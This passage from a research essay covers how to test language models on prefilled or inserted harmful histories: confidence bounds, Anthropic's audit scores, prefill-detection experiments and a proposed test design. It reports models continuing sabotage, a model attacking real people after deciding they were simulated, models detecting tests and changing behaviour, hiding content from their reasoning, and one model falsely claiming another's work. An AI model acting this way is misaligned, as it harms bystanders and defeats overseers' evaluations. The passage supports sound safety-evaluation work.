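where $N$ is the number of requests and $S_x$ is the set of states tried for request $x$. In practice, testers count the requests with at least one failure, as Struppek and colleagues did for open-weight models. This count can only rise as the tester makes more attempts, so it should always come with the number of attempts.

Failures can also cluster at certain depths. If all 40 failures in the example came from the 500 longest openings, the model failed 8% of the time there and never elsewhere. The tester could then halve the average failure rate to 1% without changing the model, by adding 2,000 short openings on which it never fails. A table of failure rates by depth avoids this problem because it would still show 8% for the longest openings.

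The three measures suit different purposes. A company that passes conversations between models could estimate how often its customers see a failure by averaging over states from its own logs. The worst failure per prompt is more useful for assessing the risk from attackers, who can try many states and keep whichever works. Failure by depth helps a developer decide which states to train on next.

### What a test without failures can prove

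Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials $n$, the upper bound is about $3/n$.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A test on three hundred short openings doesn't measure how the model handles long ones, or harmful text in the middle of a reply. One model that Lyu and colleagues trained failed on 3.8% of the shortest openings and 34.3% of the longest spans later in the reply.

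The trials must also be independent. Ten openings for each of 30 requests make 300 trials too, but if the model always fails on either all ten openings for a request or none of them, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%. Errors by the judge also weaken the bound. If the judge recognises only two thirds of harmful outputs, 300 trials without a recorded failure bound the true failure rate at about 1.5%.

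The same method works when there are a few failures. The UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Opus 5 actively continue sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for histories like these could be as high as 0.4%, about three times the observed rate.

Showing that a model resists persistent attackers takes far more testing. As calculated earlier, the model would have to fail less than once in about 11,400 attempts to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 115 independent attempts below 1%. Confirming a failure rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 trials without a failure.

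### How likely was the state?

Testers should also report how probable each supplied state is under the tested model. Readers could then separate failures in ordinary states from failures in states that the model would practically never reach by itself. Let $M$ be the set of positions that the model would normally write. The log-probability of the supplied text is

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i \in M} \log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i}).$$

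User messages, tool results and web pages remain in the context but do not enter the sum.

The total mostly reflects the length of the text, so a tester might prefer the average per token, but that can hide the one token that matters. Take an opening of 50 tokens in which the first has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and each of the others 0.9. The typical probability per token, measured by the geometric mean, is

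$$\big(10^{-8} \times 0.9^{49}\big)^{1/50} \approx 0.62,$$

which looks quite ordinary. Yet the model would choose that first token only once in a hundred million attempts. Harmful openings may often have this shape, since safety training acts mainly on the first few words. A report should therefore include the lowest token probability along with the total and the average.

These numbers describe exact wording, but the combined probability of all openings with the same effect matters more. The tester can estimate it by sampling 10,000 answers to the request, each from the start, and counting how many begin to comply. If none do, the probability is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. For a reasoning model, sampling also avoids a difficult sum over every trace that might come before the answer.

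The probability also depends on the model version. As training makes harmful openings rarer, a fixed test set moves further off-trajectory, so the same text is less probable under the later version than under the earlier one. Developers would need to recalculate the probabilities for each release, and many customers of closed models can't calculate them.

A failure can be important even if its probability is low. An opening that a model would never write is a serious problem if attackers share it. The model's own probabilities don't show whether attackers are sharing it or how much harm would follow.

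### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Large developers already test supplied states as part of broader audits. Anthropic runs about 2,900 investigations of each model, two for each of roughly 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of which are written by hand. In each investigation, an investigator model probes the tested model and can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, rewind the conversation, and insert complete turns written as if by the tested model. A separate judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen scales, each with a maximum of 10.

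One scale, full-turn prefill susceptibility, measures how concerning the model's behaviour is after the investigator has inserted harmful turns. The judge gives this score only if the investigator used a prefill, so fewer than 2,900 investigations have one.

Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on this scale, although it was better aligned on most others. It also complied more often with harmful system prompts and with system prompts that told it to deceive users. All three regressions involve text that someone other than the model put in the context before the user's latest message. Anthropic describes the absolute rates of all three as low.

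Comparing the two Sonnet models' scores is more informative than looking at either score alone, because Anthropic warns that the scores reflect its mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. An average score also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so we can't calculate from it the share of harmful histories after which the model behaves safely.

The investigator adapts to what the tested model does, which helps it find failures that a fixed list would miss. But two models may then face different inserted turns, so the distribution $D$ depends partly on the model under test. It also depends on the investigator. The Sonnet 5 audit used a more capable investigator than the Mythos 5 audit three weeks earlier, and Anthropic considers the two sets of results incomparable. Mythos 5 had also scored worse on prefill susceptibility than the earlier models in its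 own comparison, so the problem appeared in two releases in a row. The sabotage test on Opus 5 in July gave a much better result, but it used only one kind of history.

### Testing whether a model recognises inserted text

These tests all assume that a model treats inserted text much as it would treat its own. If the model can tell the difference, the test may measure how it responds to tampering, and the model may behave differently after its own mistake.

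Wang and colleagues designed their preference experiment, described earlier, to measure this ability. They used only harmless choices because a model may refuse to continue harmful text without noticing who wrote it. They included only the eight models that made the same choice every time on at least 327 questions.

The researchers inserted the start of a reasoning trace, the start of an answer or a complete earlier answer. A judge model recorded whether the tested model moved away from the inserted choice, which the researchers call resistance. Detection means the model correctly said afterwards that some of the text was not its own. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did each when the inserted text favoured the option it normally rejects. The last two columns are approximate because they combine rounded figures.

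| Inserted text | Detected | Resisted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 49% | 24% |
| Unfinished answer | 35% | 19% | 7% |
| Finished answer | 9% | 33% | 5% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had really written. Wang and colleagues summarise detection with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts that the model disowns and the share of its own texts that it accepts:

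$$\frac{0.35 + 1.00}{2} = 0.675.$$

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model scored 67.5% by catching 35% of the insertions and raising no false alarms. A model that caught 67.5% of the insertions and wrongly denied writing 32.5% of its own text would get the same score, but its denials would be much less trustworthy.

Changing how the model is questioned can also raise the detection rates. In a comparison of different questions, letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96% on inserted reasoning and from near chance to around 70% on finished answers. Asking the model whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, lowered its accuracy.

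A system-prompt warning about tampering increased both detection and resistance. With finished answers, it also made the model abandon its own untampered choices in 12% of cases instead of 1%. An evaluator who mentions tampering in advance is therefore measuring somewhat different behavior from what users see.

### What gives inserted text away

The style of inserted text mainly affects whether a model detects it, rather than whether the model resists it. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it were almost five times as high.

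Evaluators can also make insertions harder to detect. In one experiment, the researchers gave the tested model five of its own normal answers to imitate and had it write the inserted text. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for both kinds of answer, while resistance fell by less.

Some models that appear unable to recognise foreign text can recognise it when it differs enough from their own writing. Gemma 3 27B almost never detected ordinary insertions, or text in capital letters full of exclamation marks. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in a cute internet slang, it detected 96% of them.

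A model can return to safe behaviour without recognising that someone tampered with its text, so a good recovery rate is not in itself a sign of prefill awareness. The researchers repeated the experiment with objectionable content, using 331 statements and choices about ethics and AI behaviour, such as whether the model would say that gaining power was its highest priority. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. The model usually treated the inserted position as its own mistake or blamed the wording of the question.

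### Disowning a bad history

Wang and colleagues also tested longer agent histories. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent stole model weights, sabotaged research or read data without permission. They cut each transcript shortly before a further misaligned step, presented it to the tested model as its own work and let the model continue once.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. The models were far less likely to admit that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases, while most models did in less than 10%.

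When the researchers then asked Opus 4.5 whether it had produced the earlier messages, it disowned 88% of the histories. This isn't enough to show strong prefill awareness, because the experiment had no control. Researchers can't easily get Opus 4.5 to write such histories itself, so nobody knows how often it would disown ones it had written. If it also disowned 88% of those, its balanced accuracy would be $(0.88 + 0.12)/2 = 0.5$, no better than guessing.

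When a model says whether it wrote a history, its answer may partly be a judgement of the work. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every history, including most of the successful ones it had written. Other models tended to claim good work as their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took credit for a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thought process.

Testing software can leave clues too. Inspect, the evaluation software the researchers used, sometimes added a tag to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The normal transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it, and Opus 4.5 cited it in some of its explanations. On chat logs, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 34% of cases with the tags and 10% without them. On software tasks, the tags seemed to make no difference, though that test had only 47 histories.

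A third experiment gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The original turns came from public datasets, so none of the models had written those either. The test therefore measures whether a model notices that one turn doesn't match the others, which is useful for finding tampering, but it doesn't measure whether a model recognises its own work.

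### Two kinds of recognition

An earlier post by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, suggested that models seldom notice changes to their chain of thought (CoT). The results of Wang and colleagues only partly conflict with this. Four of the eight models they tested detected almost nothing, and the highest detection rates came from Claude models.

Closed models don't let outsiders write in the hidden reasoning trace, so the researchers put the reasoning in the visible reply, inside a thinking tag. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had denied writing such text, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible tag. The high detection rates might therefore not carry over to real hidden traces.

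A model may also react to foreign text without being able to report it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token while reading different texts. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

It is zero if the model is certain and 0.69, with natural logarithms, if it is torn equally between two tokens.

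Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model was then given all five sets of answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. Because this held for all five, it can't be explained by one model writing especially predictable text. The difference in certainty was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in models of about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was no more certain when reading the chat version's text than when reading other models' text.

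Part of the effect seems to come from surprise. A model's next prediction becomes less certain after a token to which it assigned a low probability, and changing the model's internal signal of surprise also changes its uncertainty. A supplied state could therefore affect what a model does just by making its choices more random, even if the model never identifies the text as foreign.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report when someone has prefilled their response, but that these reports rely on a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before the model makes that judgement. Like the earlier questions about harm, a question about prefilling may start a check that was not already running, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that awareness influenced the earlier behaviour. A low rate also doesn't prove that the model treated the text as its own.

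### How awareness can bias a safety score

Let $a$ be the share of test cases in which the model recognises the supplied text as foreign. Let $f_r$ be its failure rate in those cases and $f_u$ its failure rate in the others. The tester measures

$$F = a f_r + (1-a) f_u.$$

Suppose the model recognises 80% of the inserted histories as inserted and never fails on those. If the measured failure rate is 1%, the rate for unrecognised histories is $0.01/0.2 = 5\%$. If the model had begun the bad actions itself, its history would contain no sign of tampering, so 5% would be the better estimate of its failure rate.

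A model's ability to recognise inserted text can bias a safety test, depending on the test's purpose. If the tester wants to know how the model responds to attackers who insert text, recognising the insertion is a legitimate part of the defence, provided that attackers' text is as easy to recognise as the tester's. If the inserted history is meant to represent the model's own misbehaviour, the same ability makes the model look safer than it is.

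A model may also suspect that the whole situation is a test. This is separate from whether the context contains text the model didn't write, because a real conversation contains such text when one model takes over from another, and a test that starts from an ordinary request may contain none.

Text that a model did not write might make a situation look more like a test to it, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic used internal probes to measure signs of test awareness in Sonnet 5, and the readings were higher on real work sessions that Sonnet 5 had not written than on its own real sessions. When asked directly, however, the model rated the sessions it had not written as less likely to be tests.

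Suspicion of being tested has become common in the newest models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

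Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes the 43% figure from the model's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were safer or more harmful, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's scores in either direction.

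Counting only what a model writes would give a much lower figure in some cases. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of its audit transcripts, and one example came from a scenario with an inserted history of a rogue AI. Written mentions may also become less informative. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the AISI research, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The research did not measure how often they do this in normal use.

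Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

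That advice is sensible for failures, because a harmful act shows that the model will act that way in at least some circumstances. It works less well for successes. If the model suspected a test, its safe response doesn't show what it would have done without that suspicion.

### A test design

A better test would vary who wrote the supplied text and keep everything else as similar as possible. For a single model, it could work as follows.

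1. **Choose the states.** Use five kinds of supplied state: an unfinished answer, a harmful span in the middle of a reply, an unfinished reasoning trace, a finished earlier turn and an agent's task history. Supply each at four depths. Where the service doesn't allow one kind, report it as untested.
2. **Vary the writer.** For every request, prepare one text by another model and one that the tested model writes in imitation of its own normal responses. Have people or a separate model check that both contain about the same amount of harmful content.
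3. **Add self-written controls.** Let the tested model produce some states itself, save them, and reload them through the same software as the inserted ones. For seriously harmful histories there may be too few. Real sessions in which the model made a lesser mistake, such as deleting files without permission, can partly fill the gap. Anthropic's audit already continues some real sessions of this kind.
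4. **Hold some kinds back.** If the developer uses recovery training, leave at least one kind of state out of it completely, for instance spans in the middle of a reply. New examples of a kind that the model trained on would test a much easier form of generalisation.
5. **Include harmless cases.** Supply the first half of a crime story, a moderator's report that quotes a threat, or an agent's correct notes. The model should continue all of them. Also supply reasoning that wrongly leads towards refusal, to see whether the model can recover in that direction.
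6. **Inspect what the model receives.** Compare the raw requests for inserted and self-written states, and remove any tags or differences in formatting.

The model should continue each state without any warning. Only afterwards, in a copy of the conversation, should the tester ask who wrote the earlier text and whether the situation seems real. The results should then stay separate:

| Score | What to report |
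|---|---|
| Average failure | Harmful continuations, for each kind of state, depth and writer |
| Worst failure per request | Requests with at least one failure, and the number of attempts |
| Quality of recovery | Whether the reasoning and the actions became safe, as well as the answer |
| Harmless continuation | Legitimate text that the model continued properly |
| Detection | Inserted text disowned, and self-written text disowned |
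| Suspicion of a test | Spontaneous mentions, answers to a direct question and, where available, internal measurements |
| Probability of the state | Total, average per token and lowest token |

A combined score would hide the most important comparisons. Suppose the model fails in 2% of cases when it continues another model's text and 6% when it continues its own at the same depth. A test that used only the other model's text would understate the failure rate on the model's own text by a factor of three. If the two rates are close even though the model often recognizes that the other text is not its own, that recognition probably has little influence on the result.

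Five kinds of state at four depths make 20 combinations. With 300 trials and no failures in each, every bound is about 1%, but each has its own 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, the tester can allow each an error of 0.25%, which requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99} \approx 596$$

trials per combination, or about 12,000 for each writer. That is affordable for short replies. Agent tasks can take hours, so a tester might run only 60 for a given combination, in which case even a perfect result would leave a failure rate of almost 5% possible.
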